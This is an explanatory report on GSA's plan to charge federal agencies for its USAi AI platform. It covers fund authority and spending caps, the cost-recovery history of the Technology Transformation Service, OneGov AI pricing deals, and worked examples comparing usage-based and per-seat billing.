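GSA cites two laws as authority for the fund's spending: 40 U.S.C. 323, which originally covered distributing consumer information to the public, and 44 U.S.C. 3604, which covers electronic government projects. The wording GSA proposed for 2027 also allows spending on "interagency projects" that use information technology in innovative ways to help the government work electronically. USAi fits that last description most easily, but GSA doesn't specify which authority it relies on for the platform.

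Money in the fund stays available until GSA spends it, whereas many federal appropriations expire at the end of a fiscal year. This suits a service with unpredictable usage, because GSA can carry over what it collects in September to pay bills that arrive in October.

According to the request, GSA expects the "cost-recoverable model" to pay for "continued product development" as well as daily operations, so customers may be paying for features that don't exist yet. GSA also says agencies will spend less overall than they would on "standalone AI investments", but it provides no figures to support this.

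### GSA's reasons, and who might stay away

A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW in April that charging would help GSA meet demand, sustain the platform over the long term, and invest in its security and infrastructure. The spokesperson also said that GSA charges for its other shared services. This is only partly true, since agencies get some TTS services free.

Demand is the best of these reasons for charging. GSA had a waiting list in April, and each agency it admits needs support and uses models that the AI companies charge for. A fixed appropriation can cover these costs only if GSA limits use or takes money from other programmes. Free access also gives agencies little reason to choose a cheaper model for a simple job. The need for security is a weaker argument for a fee, because Congress could fund security directly, as it does for FedRAMP.

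A fee could also drive away some of the agencies that would benefit most. Any fixed charge would cost a small agency more per employee. An agency that doubts whether AI is useful now has to find money for USAi before trying it, although GSA launched the platform so that agencies could experiment before buying. Nextgov/FCW's article on the plan quotes no one making this objection, but the concern is reasonable, and GSA could test it by publishing how many of its trial agencies signed up to pay.

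The objection is strongest against a large platform fee. Usage costs deter agencies less, since an agency that tries a few prompts would owe little. GSA could keep most of the benefit of the trial by charging small agencies a lower fee or letting newcomers use the platform free for a few months.

### How one agency pays another

Federal agencies usually buy services from each other through an interagency agreement. The customer and the supplier agree on the work, the price and the period, and the customer commits money from its own budget. The supplier then does the work and bills for it, and the payment moves between government accounts. For USAi, GSA would keep what it needs to run the platform and would pay the AI companies for the use of their models.

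The two agencies should sign an agreement before work begins. Congress gives each agency a set amount of money, and an agency that works for another without an agreement risks adding to the other's funding without Congress's approval. Budget lawyers call this augmenting an appropriation.

The paperwork can be slow. According to Federal News Network's account of a 2016 report by GSA's inspector general, staff at 18F, a technology consultancy that was part of TTS, said an agreement took 35 to 65 days. They blamed legal reviews at GSA and slow signatures at customer agencies. The figures are ten years old, and a standard agreement for USAi may be faster. But if joining the paid service takes two months, the wait could cancel out the few weeks USAi might save on a security approval.

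Metered use adds another difficulty, because nobody knows in advance how much an agency's employees will use the models. The agency will probably have to commit an estimated sum, then either add to it or stop using the service when the money runs out. The API's weekly spending caps for individual users should help the agency stay within that sum.

### The cap on the fund

Congress caps how much GSA can spend from the fund each year. GSA asked Congress to remove the cap for 2027, citing USAi as an example of a service the cap could limit as demand grows.

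The cap covers customers' payments as well as appropriations. In its draft bill for 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) set it at a combined $150 million for "appropriations, revenues, reimbursements, and collections." Anything above that would stay in the fund until Congress allowed GSA to spend it. According to GSA, money carried over from earlier years also counts toward the cap.

The committee proposed an appropriation of $70 million, which would leave room for at most $80 million from customers. As an invented example, suppose the fund's other paid programmes needed $60 million of that $80 million, leaving $20 million for USAi. If agencies then used and paid for $25 million of USAi services, GSA would have the cash to cover its costs but could not spend the last $5 million. It would have to limit use, turn agencies away or cut another service.

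A supplier that charges for use can normally meet extra demand because each extra sale brings in money, but GSA can do so only until the fund reaches its cap. The AI companies' charges would count toward the cap even if GSA passed them on without a markup. The spokesperson's argument that payments free GSA from relying "solely" on appropriations is only partly right, because GSA still needs Congress's permission to spend the payments.

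USAi shares the space under the fund's cap with other programmes. To simplify TTS's finances, GSA plans to move eRulemaking's collections from another account into the fund in fiscal year 2027. This would leave less space for USAi if the cap does not change.

Neither GSA nor the committee explains why the cap includes customers' payments. The likely reason is that the payments come from money Congress gave other agencies, so without a limit GSA could expand a programme as far as its customers would pay for, without Congress voting on its size.

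GSA has a similar dispute with Congress over its buildings. Agencies pay GSA rent, but since fiscal year 2011 Congress has limited its spending to less than it collects. GSA says it therefore cannot maintain the buildings to the standard its tenants are paying for. A USAi customer could have the same complaint if it paid for a service that GSA was not allowed to expand.

GSA's case against the cap is strong for the AI companies' charges, which GSA just passes on. It is weaker for the platform fee, which pays for GSA's own staff and systems, because Congress has good reason to watch their growth. Congress could satisfy both sides by exempting the AI companies' charges and keeping the platform fee under the cap.

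### What Congress has done for 2027

The House Appropriations Committee turned down both of GSA's requests in its draft of 9 April 2026, less than a week after GSA published its budget. It offered $1 million less than GSA wanted and kept a cap. It also told GSA to send Congress a spending plan and an explanation for each project in the fund within 60 days of the bill becoming law. If Congress keeps that requirement, it will receive a breakdown of USAi's costs, though the public may not see it.

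The full committee approved the bill on 22 April by 34 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Financial Services and General Government*). Two days later it sent the bill to the House as H.R. 8495 (govinfo, *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2027*, 2026). The draft is older than the vote, so the sums for the fund may have changed. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on GSA's budget on 13 May, with GSA administrator Edward Forst as the witness (Hill Heat, *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

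Congress then fell behind on its spending bills. By 1 September the House had passed only three of the twelve annual bills, and the Senate's committee had not finished any, according to Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. To avoid repeating the previous year's 43-day government shutdown, both chambers passed a temporary funding bill, known as a continuing resolution. The House gave its final approval on 1 September, by coincidence the day GSA's price notice for USAi appeared. President Trump signed the bill the next evening, according to Williams (2026), in *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*.

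The law expires on 11 December 2026. At the end of November, another temporary extension looked more likely than a full budget, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House had reportedly suggested 31 March as the new end date, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress chooses March, half of USAi's first paid year will have passed before Congress settles the fund's budget.

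A continuing resolution generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, and usually under the previous year's conditions. Unless Congress wrote in an exception, the old cap on the fund probably still applies, and GSA began charging without the freedom it had asked for.

USAi's customers have a similar problem, because they have to pay for it from budgets that continue at 2026 levels, and USAi was free for nearly all of that year. An agency that wants to stay may have to take the money from another technology project. Having to do that may discourage some agencies more than the price itself, at least until Congress passes a full budget.

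### The Acquisition Services Fund and 18F's losses

TTS has a poor record of covering its costs, but most of that record concerns a different fund, the Acquisition Services Fund. That is a revolving fund, in which customers' payments are supposed to replace what GSA spends on serving them, and the law requires it to recover its costs in full. The wording that GSA and the House committee proposed for the Federal Citizen Services Fund includes no such requirement, and that fund also gets an annual appropriation. Full cost recovery for USAi therefore looks like GSA's own policy, and GSA might be able to cover a shortfall with some of the appropriation.

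The older losses still matter because the same unit has to estimate USAi's costs and set its prices. The clearest example is 18F, which GSA launched in fiscal year 2014 to build digital services for other agencies and bill them for the work. By the third quarter of fiscal year 2016, 18F had lost a total of $31.66 million.

The inspector general found that 18F's managers had repeatedly overestimated revenue and hired more people than it could support. The workforce grew by 500% between 2014 and 2016, mostly in senior pay grades. From October 2014 to July 2016, staff spent 52% of their time on work they couldn't bill. They spent almost 14,000 hours on outreach, such as speaking at events, and 727 hours on a new logo and brand. Three employees worked elsewhere for six to twelve months without reimbursement, though managers knew this would hurt cost recovery.

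In an internal discussion in February 2016, 18F's director of operations wrote that some of its leaders didn't care about the losses. Staff also began work before agreements were signed, despite at least 22 warnings from GSA's lawyers and 13 from its finance office. The staff said customers often needed help immediately and might go elsewhere if they had to wait.

GSA accepted the recommendations. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, who was also running TTS, said new hires now needed an extra review and had to be justified by billable work. He also said 18F's revenue had risen by 69% in a year and GSA had a plan to recover all of its costs by 2019. The inspector general reported that managers had already moved the date to 2020. 18F's acting director, David Zvenyach, said 18F had switched to monthly billing and brought in outsiders to review its finances.

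USAi should be less exposed to such losses in one respect, because it passes on the AI companies' charges instead of guessing them in advance. The platform fee is riskier because GSA has to pay for a team before it knows how many agencies will share the cost, and 18F got this kind of estimate wrong. If GSA set a flat fee assuming that 85 agencies would join, the total implied by its plans for the end of 2026, and only 40 did, the fees would bring in less than half of what it expected. GSA would then have to raise the fee, cut the team or use money intended for other programmes.

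### When TTS put service before recovery

In 2021 TTS leaders told staff to put delivering services ahead of recovering costs. The inspector general's office later called this "a flagrant and intentional violation" of the law behind the Acquisition Services Fund, according to Government Executive's *GSA is at a 'critical juncture' to salvage faith in TTS*. By mid-2022 TTS had an operating deficit of about $30 million.

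TTS's business volume grew from $96 million in fiscal year 2021 to $112 million in 2022 and $131 million in 2023, although it missed its 2023 target of $157 million. In April 2023 GSA still projected a loss of about $29 million. More customers do not help if each one costs more to serve than it pays, so USAi's growing list of agencies is little evidence that its finances are sound.

Ann Lewis, who became head of TTS in late 2022, said that teams had begun regular reviews of their programmes and budgets and were working on a new pricing model for Login.gov. GSA also hired a chief operating officer for TTS. But Lewis defended part of the earlier thinking, arguing that TTS also provided value through products that many agencies could reuse, and that focusing only on cost recovery was a "disservice to our agency partners and the public".

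Her argument works well for a shared service, because if USAi spares a dozen agencies from building the same tool, the government saves money even if GSA loses some. But it supports an open subsidy that Congress has agreed to. The deficit appeared even though the revolving fund did not allow such a subsidy.

### Login.gov's false assurances

Login.gov's failure was more serious for its customers because they paid for something they didn't get. TTS told them that the sign-in service met Identity Assurance Level 2, a NIST standard for checking people's identities. The standard required a physical or biometric comparison, such as matching a person's face or fingerprints. Login.gov instead had an outside company compare details from identity cards with commercial records.

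The inspector general found that the service had never met the standard. Federal News Network reported in 2023 that, between 2018 and 2022, the service gained 22 customer agencies under false pretences and charged them $10 million for services that fell short of what they had been promised. Some of the false assurances were in the interagency agreements. Officials should have corrected these assurances from 2019 onwards but didn't tell customers until February 2022, after an article in *Wired* drew attention to how the service checked identities.

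Sonny Hashmi, then head of the Federal Acquisition Service, told the inspector general that the Login.gov team had too much autonomy and was under pressure to "close deals, increase revenue and achieve cost recovery". He said this combination led the team to invent its own understanding of the standard. The inspector general attributed the core failure to the Federal Acquisition Service itself, which had not properly overseen TTS.

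Pressure to recover costs can't be the whole explanation, because Login.gov's false assurances continued after TTS's leaders told staff in 2021 to give cost recovery less weight. Weak management could produce either failure, and it let one team spend money it didn't have and another sell a service it couldn't deliver.

GSA called the misrepresentations "completely unacceptable" and pointed out it had referred the matter to the inspector general itself. It reassigned Login.gov's director, began reviewing the bills and set up a team of lawyers for its technology programmes. Lewis said Login.gov charged the same fee for all identity checks, whether or not a customer had asked for the higher standard. She also said there had been no security breach and the service had hundreds of other controls.

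No one has accused USAi of anything similar. But its customers rely on GSA's word about the platform's security and the results of model tests, just as Login.gov's customers relied on GSA's word about a technical standard. Before signing, an agency should ask for evidence that GSA meets any standard named in the agreement, and for a term that guarantees a refund if GSA turns out not to have met it.

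### The unit's condition in 2025

The inspector general's office next assessed TTS when USAi was two months old. Its *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), dated 8 October, reported that after nearly nine years, TTS was again forecast to miss its cost recovery requirement for the Acquisition Services Fund. Every audit or evaluation of TTS or its components had found management weaknesses.

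TTS had also lost 67% of its staff since late January 2025. Its director announced in March that it would end all work that was not critical or required by law, including 18F. He told the inspector general's office that TTS had to be more selective about projects to have the capacity to do them well. He named five priority programmes for fiscal year 2026, as well as two internal projects. The five programmes included Login.gov and FedRAMP, but not USAi.

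The inspector general's office concluded that the smaller staff and the history of weak controls put TTS at risk of misspending money and giving its customers worse service. A smaller staff costs less, which should make it easier to break even, but a paid service also needs people to set rates, prepare agreements and correct bills. GSA's central finance office had also lost about 30% of its staff through a resignation programme. The inspector general's office linked those departures to late work on GSA's annual accounts and breakdowns in financial controls.

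GSA planned to rebuild some of this capacity. For fiscal year 2027, it requested money for 11 more full-time positions across FedRAMP and TTS's engineering and digital services divisions, but it did not assign any of them to USAi by name.

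## How OneGov discounts could reach USAi users

USAi customers pay for the models their staff use, so the prices GSA gets from the AI companies affect every bill. GSA has negotiated large discounts with several of these companies through OneGov, and Palmer said in October that GSA wanted to pass the savings on. But agencies use the OneGov agreements to buy products such as ChatGPT for themselves, and GSA does not appear to have published anything that applies the discounts to USAi.

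### How a OneGov agreement works

GSA designed OneGov to get lower prices by treating the government as one customer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). Agencies had been negotiating separately, and some paid much more than others for the same software. GSA's online guide for OneGov buyers, *OneGov IT*, listed 23 discounts by the end of August 2026, many of them for ordinary office and security software.

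GSA negotiates a OneGov agreement with the company that makes a product, setting the price and standard terms, usually for sale through the Multiple Award Schedule. The agreement doesn't include a purchase, so an agency that wants the product has to place its own order. The agency must still follow the usual rules for Schedule orders, such as getting quotes, and it can try to negotiate a lower price.

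Many of the early offers went through resellers, which sell other companies' software and often help to install it. GSA describes this arrangement as a transition and wants more contracts directly with the manufacturers. GSA says agencies can order under its newest agreement with OpenAI from the company itself, through resellers, or through "supported cloud marketplaces". These are online shops where cloud companies sell other firms' products alongside their own. On its purchasing page, however, GSA tells buyers of ChatGPT and Claude to contact a reseller.

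Agencies can also let a contractor order for them at OneGov prices. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs large public health insurance programmes, was the first agency to use Amazon's OneGov deal for cloud services. Its contractor GDIT moved agency systems to the cloud at the negotiated rate, FedScoop reported. So a discount can reach an agency through an intermediary. For USAi, that would be GSA, buying for dozens of agencies at once.

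### From a dollar per agency to a discount on use

The first AI agreements had nominal prices. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year, according to GSA (2025). Six days later Anthropic made a $1 offer to all three branches of government, and GSA then announced Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. GSA's guide lists the Anthropic price as $1 per user rather than per agency, so a department with 50,000 users would have paid $50,000 for Claude and $1 for ChatGPT.

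xAI charged $0.42 per agency for 18 months. The company also offered an upgrade to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and a closer fit with federal security standards, according to GSA. The cheap version was therefore partly an advertisement for the expensive one.

Laura Stanton, the acting head of the Federal Acquisition Service, said GSA had started the deals because agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchasing process. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the deals, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products.

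The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals were all due to end on 30 September 2026. In mid-August Smeltzer said that some companies had agreed to extend their offers and others were considering new ones, as reported in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. OpenAI's new agreement came on 10 September. Anthropic first extended its old price to 31 October, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and then announced a new agreement on 27 October. Google extended its price to 15 November and later to February 2027. These are the terms on GSA's purchasing page as of 25 November:

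| Company and product | Price | Available until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
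| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude based on how much they use them. An agency that paid $1 for ChatGPT in the first year and now uses tokens with a list price of $200,000 owes $100,000 after a 50% discount.

Paying by the token is also harder to budget for. The research firm Gartner says the costs are difficult to predict because suppliers reveal little about how they count and bill tokens, according to FedScoop. Under the flat deals, the AI companies covered the cost of heavy use, whereas with token billing "a small group of power users" can run up a disproportionate share of the bill, warned Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester.

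### The other terms of the OpenAI agreement

The OpenAI agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026. It has no access fee, minimum order or commitment to spend. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company is waiving its normal licence fee of $15 per user per month. This saves an agency with 1,000 users $180,000 a year, regardless of how much they use the service. OpenAI also promises usage estimates, spending controls and training, and offers verified government bodies half-price access to Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders.

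Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a post on a small blog, reports three more terms from GSA's summary of the agreement. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and cost savings, the two sides will assess progress after a year, and the government gets "most-favored pricing protections". Such protections usually bar the seller from giving comparable customers a better price, so their value depends on which customers count as comparable. The usage data may be more useful, because GSA could then know how much agencies use ChatGPT before its next negotiation.

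Accounts of the security terms differ slightly. GSA says the discount covers models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which implies it covers others too. Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*, based partly on a document describing the deal, reports that the agreement restricts access to authorised environments. Agencies would be wise to assume the stricter terms apply.

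### What it would take to pass the savings on

A OneGov discount lowers a USAi bill only if GSA buys model access under the OneGov agreement, or at a matching price, and bills agencies without a markup. Suppose an agency's use of an OpenAI model would cost $100 at list price. If GSA pays $50 and bills $50, the agency gets the whole discount. If GSA pays $100 under another contract, the agency saves nothing, even without a markup.

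The phrase "passthrough usage costs" suggests that GSA won't add a markup. There is less evidence about what GSA itself pays, because no public document appears to connect USAi's purchases with the OneGov agreements.

The closest statement on whether OneGov discounts extend to USAi users is an answer in GSA's OneGov guide, where GSA promises agencies the same baseline prices "regardless of who issues the order or which channel is used." Taken literally, this would cover an order that GSA places for USAi. But it describes how OneGov is meant to work in general, and Anthropic's new agreement already departs from it by giving the discount to direct buyers first.

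The current OpenAI and Anthropic discounts may not reach USAi users, because GSA's multi-year contracts for the platform are months older than the discounts and may set different prices.

OpenAI says each agency using its offer "places and funds its own order". On USAi, GSA would place the order instead. GSA and its customers are all eligible for the discount as federal agencies, but that doesn't mean a single GSA order can serve all of them.

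### Models reached through cloud companies

The biggest uncertainty is who sells the models to GSA. Microsoft's Azure appears to host USAi's OpenAI models, so GSA may be paying Microsoft for them.

OpenAI limits its half-price offer to "eligible first-party usage". It doesn't define this term in the offer, but the term most naturally means usage that OpenAI itself provides and bills. On its government page, OpenAI also lists the OneGov deal separately from the options to run its technology on Azure or in Amazon's government cloud. The discount therefore probably doesn't cover OpenAI models on Azure.

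The doubt remains despite GSA's reference to cloud marketplaces. An agency can buy ChatGPT through a cloud company's marketplace while OpenAI still runs the service, which is a different purchase from sending requests to a copy of the model that Microsoft runs.

GSA could get around this by connecting USAi to OpenAI's own API. The offer includes the API, according to OpenAI Academy's *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026), and OpenAI says a version of the API has FedRAMP approval at the moderate level. But GSA would then have to replace Azure's content filter or leave the filtering to agencies.

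Anthropic is clearer about whether its discount applies to purchases through cloud providers. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says the 40% discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. It applies to direct purchases now and will apply through cloud providers "in the coming months". This is the best published evidence that a discount could reach USAi without any change to how the platform works. But if GSA gets Claude through Amazon or Google, USAi customers may have to wait for the discount.

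The Google and xAI deals offer few savings that could be passed on to USAi users. Google's $0.47 deal gives an agency Gemini for Government, a separate product, and doesn't set a price for the tokens the agency sends to Gemini through USAi. The same is true of xAI's $0.42 offer. Meta has no entry of its own in GSA's table of AI deals, and Perplexity is in the table but supplies no models to USAi's API. The remaining companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, supply most of the API's models.

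GSA may be able to get a smaller saving from the cloud companies. Its August guide listed 20% off Azure usage, 20% off Google's own cloud services, and up to $1 billion in Amazon credits shared among agencies. The Google offer was due to expire in September. GSA doesn't specify in the guide whether the percentage discounts apply to AI models. If the Azure discount did, the $100 of OpenAI usage would cost $80, compared with $50 under OpenAI's own agreement.

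An agency considering USAi can resolve most of this by asking GSA for three prices for each model it expects to use: the supplier's list price, what GSA pays, and what GSA will charge the agency.

### What the reported savings measure

GSA reports large savings from OneGov. Stanton put the total at $1.6 billion in August 2026, and the September announcement of the OpenAI deal gave a figure of about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements, so the rest of the programme had saved less than $300 million.

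GSA doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculated these figures. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), from a small website about AI, describes the AI figure as GSA's own unaudited calculation against list prices. This is plausible because GSA's guide gives many discounts as percentages off standard or list prices, but GSA should publish the method.

GSA could record a saving against list price even when an agency's spending rises. If an agency that has never paid for AI takes a $1 subscription with a list price of $500,000, the recorded saving could be $499,999, although the agency is spending a dollar more than before. If the agency later uses tokens with a list price of $300,000 and pays half, the recorded saving is $150,000 and its spending rises by another $150,000. The first saving would be real only if the agency would otherwise have paid $500,000, and it probably wouldn't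 have.

GSA says the AI agreements expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees, so the $1.4 billion in savings works out at $400 each. Many of those employees may not use the tools. For comparison, OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. If GSA counted the full price of licences for people who rarely or never signed in, much of the $1.4 billion is the value of licences agencies didn't need.

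With a percentage discount, savings and spending can grow together. Anthropic estimates that the discounts in its new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If that figure comes entirely from the 40% discount, the government would pay $1.5 billion for usage worth $2.5 billion at list prices.

An agency that was already paying full price for ChatGPT or Claude will still spend less for the same use. But a budget officer can't use GSA's total to tell whether their agency is one of these, or to predict what USAi customers will save.

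### Whether cheap deals create dependence

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 research paper that the nominal prices hid the real cost, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. A one-dollar price makes a deal sound exciting and safe, she argued, but the costs of running the tool and depending on it "arrive later". Employees build their routines and saved projects around one product, and although they could technically switch, most people don't because it is such a nuisance. Tillipman said she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account.

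Cancelling the subscription may not end an agency's dependence, either. In a Thomson Reuters study from July, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved. Staff who lose a tool they like may keep using it through a personal account, where the agency has no control over its data.

Dependence also weakens the buyer's bargaining position at renewal. Tillipman noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, warns about below-cost entry prices. She urged agencies to secure good terms while the deals were still cheap, because their leverage "will not survive renewal". The renewal terms known in August gave her argument some support. Google's distributor said customers "must renew at a per user price" once the promotion ended.

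The worry predates the AI deals. After cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help and received "free" upgrades. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents this as one of several cautionary tales for the AI deals.

The September and October agreements are the first real test of Tillipman's prediction, which was partly right. Prices rose sharply for agencies that use ChatGPT heavily, but the government seems to have kept some leverage, since it got a 50% discount for more than two years with no spending commitment. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, predicted in December 2025 that the price wouldn't stay at $1 and that companies would base the new price on usage and their costs. The new prices are based on usage, but it's hard to tell from a percentage off list price whether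 they also reflect costs.

GSA says OneGov does not lock agencies in, because agencies still choose their products and suppliers still compete for orders. The discounts also last long enough to give agencies time to plan. However, GSA's promise of "stable, discounted pricing" goes too far if the discount is the only protection. If OpenAI doubled its list price, an agency paying half of that price would also pay twice as much. A most-favoured pricing clause might not help, because other customers would be paying more too.

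The long terms also give employees two more years to form habits. The OpenAI and Anthropic discounts end at almost the same time, around the start of 2029. GSA could use that to make the companies compete with each other, but only if agencies are willing and able to switch.

The better answer to Tillipman is that USAi could make agencies less dependent on a single AI company. Employees who use several companies' models through one chat window get used to that window more than to ChatGPT or Claude, so their agency can move to a cheaper model without teaching everyone a new product. But this only helps with work done on USAi. An agency whose staff mostly use ChatGPT Enterprise will be about as dependent on OpenAI as before.

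USAi also followed the pattern of the company deals, in that GSA let agencies get used to using it for a year before posting a charge. GSA has less reason than a company to take advantage of this, because it says it wants only to recover its costs. But those costs include the AI companies' prices, which GSA can negotiate but not control.

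## How an agency's bill is built, and what it competes with

Assuming GSA adds no markup to the AI companies' charges, an agency's bill for USAi is:

Bill = platform fee + the sum, over all models, of (tokens × list price per token × (1 − discount))

Suppose an agency uses 100 million tokens of one model at a list price of $5 per million, with a 50% discount, and 200 million tokens of a cheaper model at $1 per million, with no discount. It owes $250 for the first model and $200 for the second, plus the platform fee. AI companies usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so a real bill would probably have two lines for each model.

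An agency can estimate its token use from a trial and look up list prices, but it can't calculate its bill because GSA hasn't published the size or basis of the platform fee. GSA also hasn't published whether there is a minimum payment, or what happens when an agency's usage costs more than the money it has set aside.

Overspending is a legal problem for a federal agency as well as a financial one, because it generally can't spend money that Congress hasn't given it. Before signing, an agency should find out whether GSA would cut off access until the agency adds money, or keep the service running and bill for the excess.

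### What GSA charges for its other shared services

GSA has priced its other shared services in different ways. Cloud.gov, where agencies run their own software, has come closest to charging a "platform fee plus" usage. According to *Changes to cloud.gov services and prices* (2019), agencies paid a monthly access fee and a charge for the computer memory they reserved. From October 2019, the access fee was $1,550 for a prototype, $2,070 for a low-risk system and $9,300 for a moderate-risk one, and memory cost $130 per gigabyte a month. An agency with a moderate-risk system and 8 gigabytes of memory paid $10,340 a month, of which 90% was the access fee.

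Those prices were about 24% higher than the previous ones. GSA raised them to meet the cost-recovery rule of the Acquisition Services Fund, which paid for Cloud.gov. Agencies kept their old rates until their agreements came up for renewal. GSA wants USAi to cover its costs too, so a customer has reason to ask how long its rate will last.

Cloud.gov has since switched to prepaid annual credits, which agencies can spend on any of its services. The smallest paid package is $30,000 for 600 credits, or $50 per credit, while the largest customers pay $39. If GSA priced USAi this way, small agencies would pay the highest rates.

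Login.gov charges by use. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in July 2025 that agencies paid 10 cents a month for each person who signed in, with lower rates for large volumes, and paid more for identity checks. The minimum charge was $2,500. GSA cut these prices on 1 July 2026, according to *Lower pricing effective in July*, a newsletter for Login.gov's customers, but sent the details to officials at each agency instead of publishing them. GSA could be handling USAi's rates the same way.

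GSA charges by the person for employees' identity cards. Its *View price list* lists a price of $3.95 per card per month, so an agency with 1,000 cardholders pays $3,950 a month.

### Why GSA bills by use

The main alternative to billing by use is a seat licence, a fixed monthly price for each person with an account. In May, according to MeriTalk, Whitman described an "inertia problem" with seats, saying that agencies don't want to buy everyone a licence just to try a tool. He said nobody knew what it was worth to give every employee a chatbot, so the idea of USAi was to give everyone access and collect data.

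The wide gap he found between heavy and light users is the main argument against per-seat pricing, because an agency pays as much for someone who asks one question a month as for someone who works with a model all day. GSA hasn't published figures on the gap, so an agency can't use the trial to predict how many of its staff will be heavy users.

Billing by use also protects GSA. If it charged a flat price and one agency's use tripled, GSA would owe the AI companies more without collecting more. FedScoop reports that businesses have also been moving quickly from per-seat pricing to usage pricing.

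The drawback is that the agency takes on the risk of a high bill, and its light users may start to use the platform more. When GSA evaluated its own chat tool, the employees who responded were most interested in guidelines and in training on practical uses such as coding. If an agency provides that training and it works, use will rise and so will the bill. An agency that bases its budget on the first few months, when use is low, will probably set aside too little.

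### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an agency has 1,000 employees. In one month, 100 of them use 10 million tokens each and the other 900 use 100,000 tokens each. The heavy users total 1,000 million tokens and the light users 90 million, for a combined 1,090 million. At $5 per million tokens, the agency owes $5,450, or $2,725 with a 50% discount, before the platform fee.

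At list price, each heavy user costs $50 and each light user costs 50 cents. If the agency instead bought everyone a seat at $20 a month, it would pay $20,000. It would spend $18,000 of that on the 900 light users, who together use only $450 worth of tokens.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible manager wouldn't buy 1,000 seats. Seats for the 100 heavy users would cost $2,000, which is less than even the discounted usage bill. But the manager would have to know in advance who the heavy users were, and the other 900 employees would have no access. Billing by use is therefore most valuable while an agency is still finding out who needs the tool.

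Automated work through the API could reverse the result. Suppose the agency also runs a program that checks 50,000 records every working day, using 10,000 tokens for each. Over 20 working days the program uses 10,000 million tokens, about nine times as many as all the employees together. The usage bill rises to $55,450, or $27,725 with the discount, both more than the $20,000 for seats. The break-even point is 4,000 million tokens a month at list price and 8,000 million with the discount.

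Seats are cheaper here only if they cover the program's tokens, and AI companies usually bill API use separately. Seats could more realistically become cheaper if employees start using AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, from their ordinary accounts. If each of the 100 heavy users went from 10 million tokens to 100 million, the agency would use almost as much as it did with the program. A flat price per seat would then be cheaper, provided the supplier didn't limit use.

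The platform fee could affect an agency's bill more than any of this. The table takes the example with the 50% discount and without the automated program, and adds fees like those GSA charges for its other services. It also shows an agency of 50 people with the same mix of heavy and light users. GSA's other services do different jobs, so the amounts are not forecasts of USAi's fee.

| Monthly charge | Total, 1,000 staff | Per person | Total, 50 staff | Per person |
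|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage plus a flat $9,300, as on Cloud.gov in 2019 | $12,025 | $12 | $9,436 | $189 |
| Usage plus $3.95 per person, as for identity cards | $6,675 | $7 | $334 | $7 |
| Usage plus $0.10 per active user, as on Login.gov in 2025, ignoring the minimum | $2,825 | $3 | $141 | $3 |
| A $20 seat for everyone | $20,000 | $20 | $1,000 | $20 |

Under the flat fee, the larger agency still pays much less than it would for seats, but the small one pays more than nine times as much. A small agency should therefore ask how GSA calculates the fee before it asks about discounts.

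### Keeping use under control

Whitman warned in May that agencies need to control API use from a central point, "because that stuff can get out of hand real quick". USAi's limit of three chat requests a second lets a program with one API key make 259,200 requests a day. At 2,000 tokens per request and $5 per million tokens, those requests would use 518 million tokens and cost about $2,600. In just over two days, the program would cost as much as the monthly bill for all 1,000 employees in the example.

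GSA advises AI buyers to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. USAi's weekly spending caps for individual API users help with this, but the total an agency can spend grows with the number of users. Twenty developers with $100 caps can spend $2,000 a week, or more than $8,000 a month.

A cap can also stop useful work, for example by cutting off a program that is sorting public comments before a deadline. The agency needs alerts well before it reaches the cap, perhaps at 50% and 80% of the budget, and an official who can raise the cap at short notice.

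Usage reports should break down the cost by office, project and model. A manager can't tell from a single total whether more employees are using the tool or one badly written program is sending repeated requests. The breakdown by model matters because a cheaper model may be good enough for routine work. If the agency in the example moved half of its heavy users' tokens to a model that cost $1 per million, its bill at list price would fall from $5,450 to $3,450.

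According to FedScoop, Palmer said in October that he was working on standardising telemetry, the automatic records of how people and programs use a system. If the records for different models become easier to compare, agencies will more easily see which model does a job most cheaply.

However, the costs in a usage report may not match the bill. GSA gives Login.gov's customers self-service reports but warns in *Lower pricing effective in July* that the data is "not representative of billing information". A USAi customer should ask whether its bill will match the costs in its console.

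### USAi compared with a direct purchase

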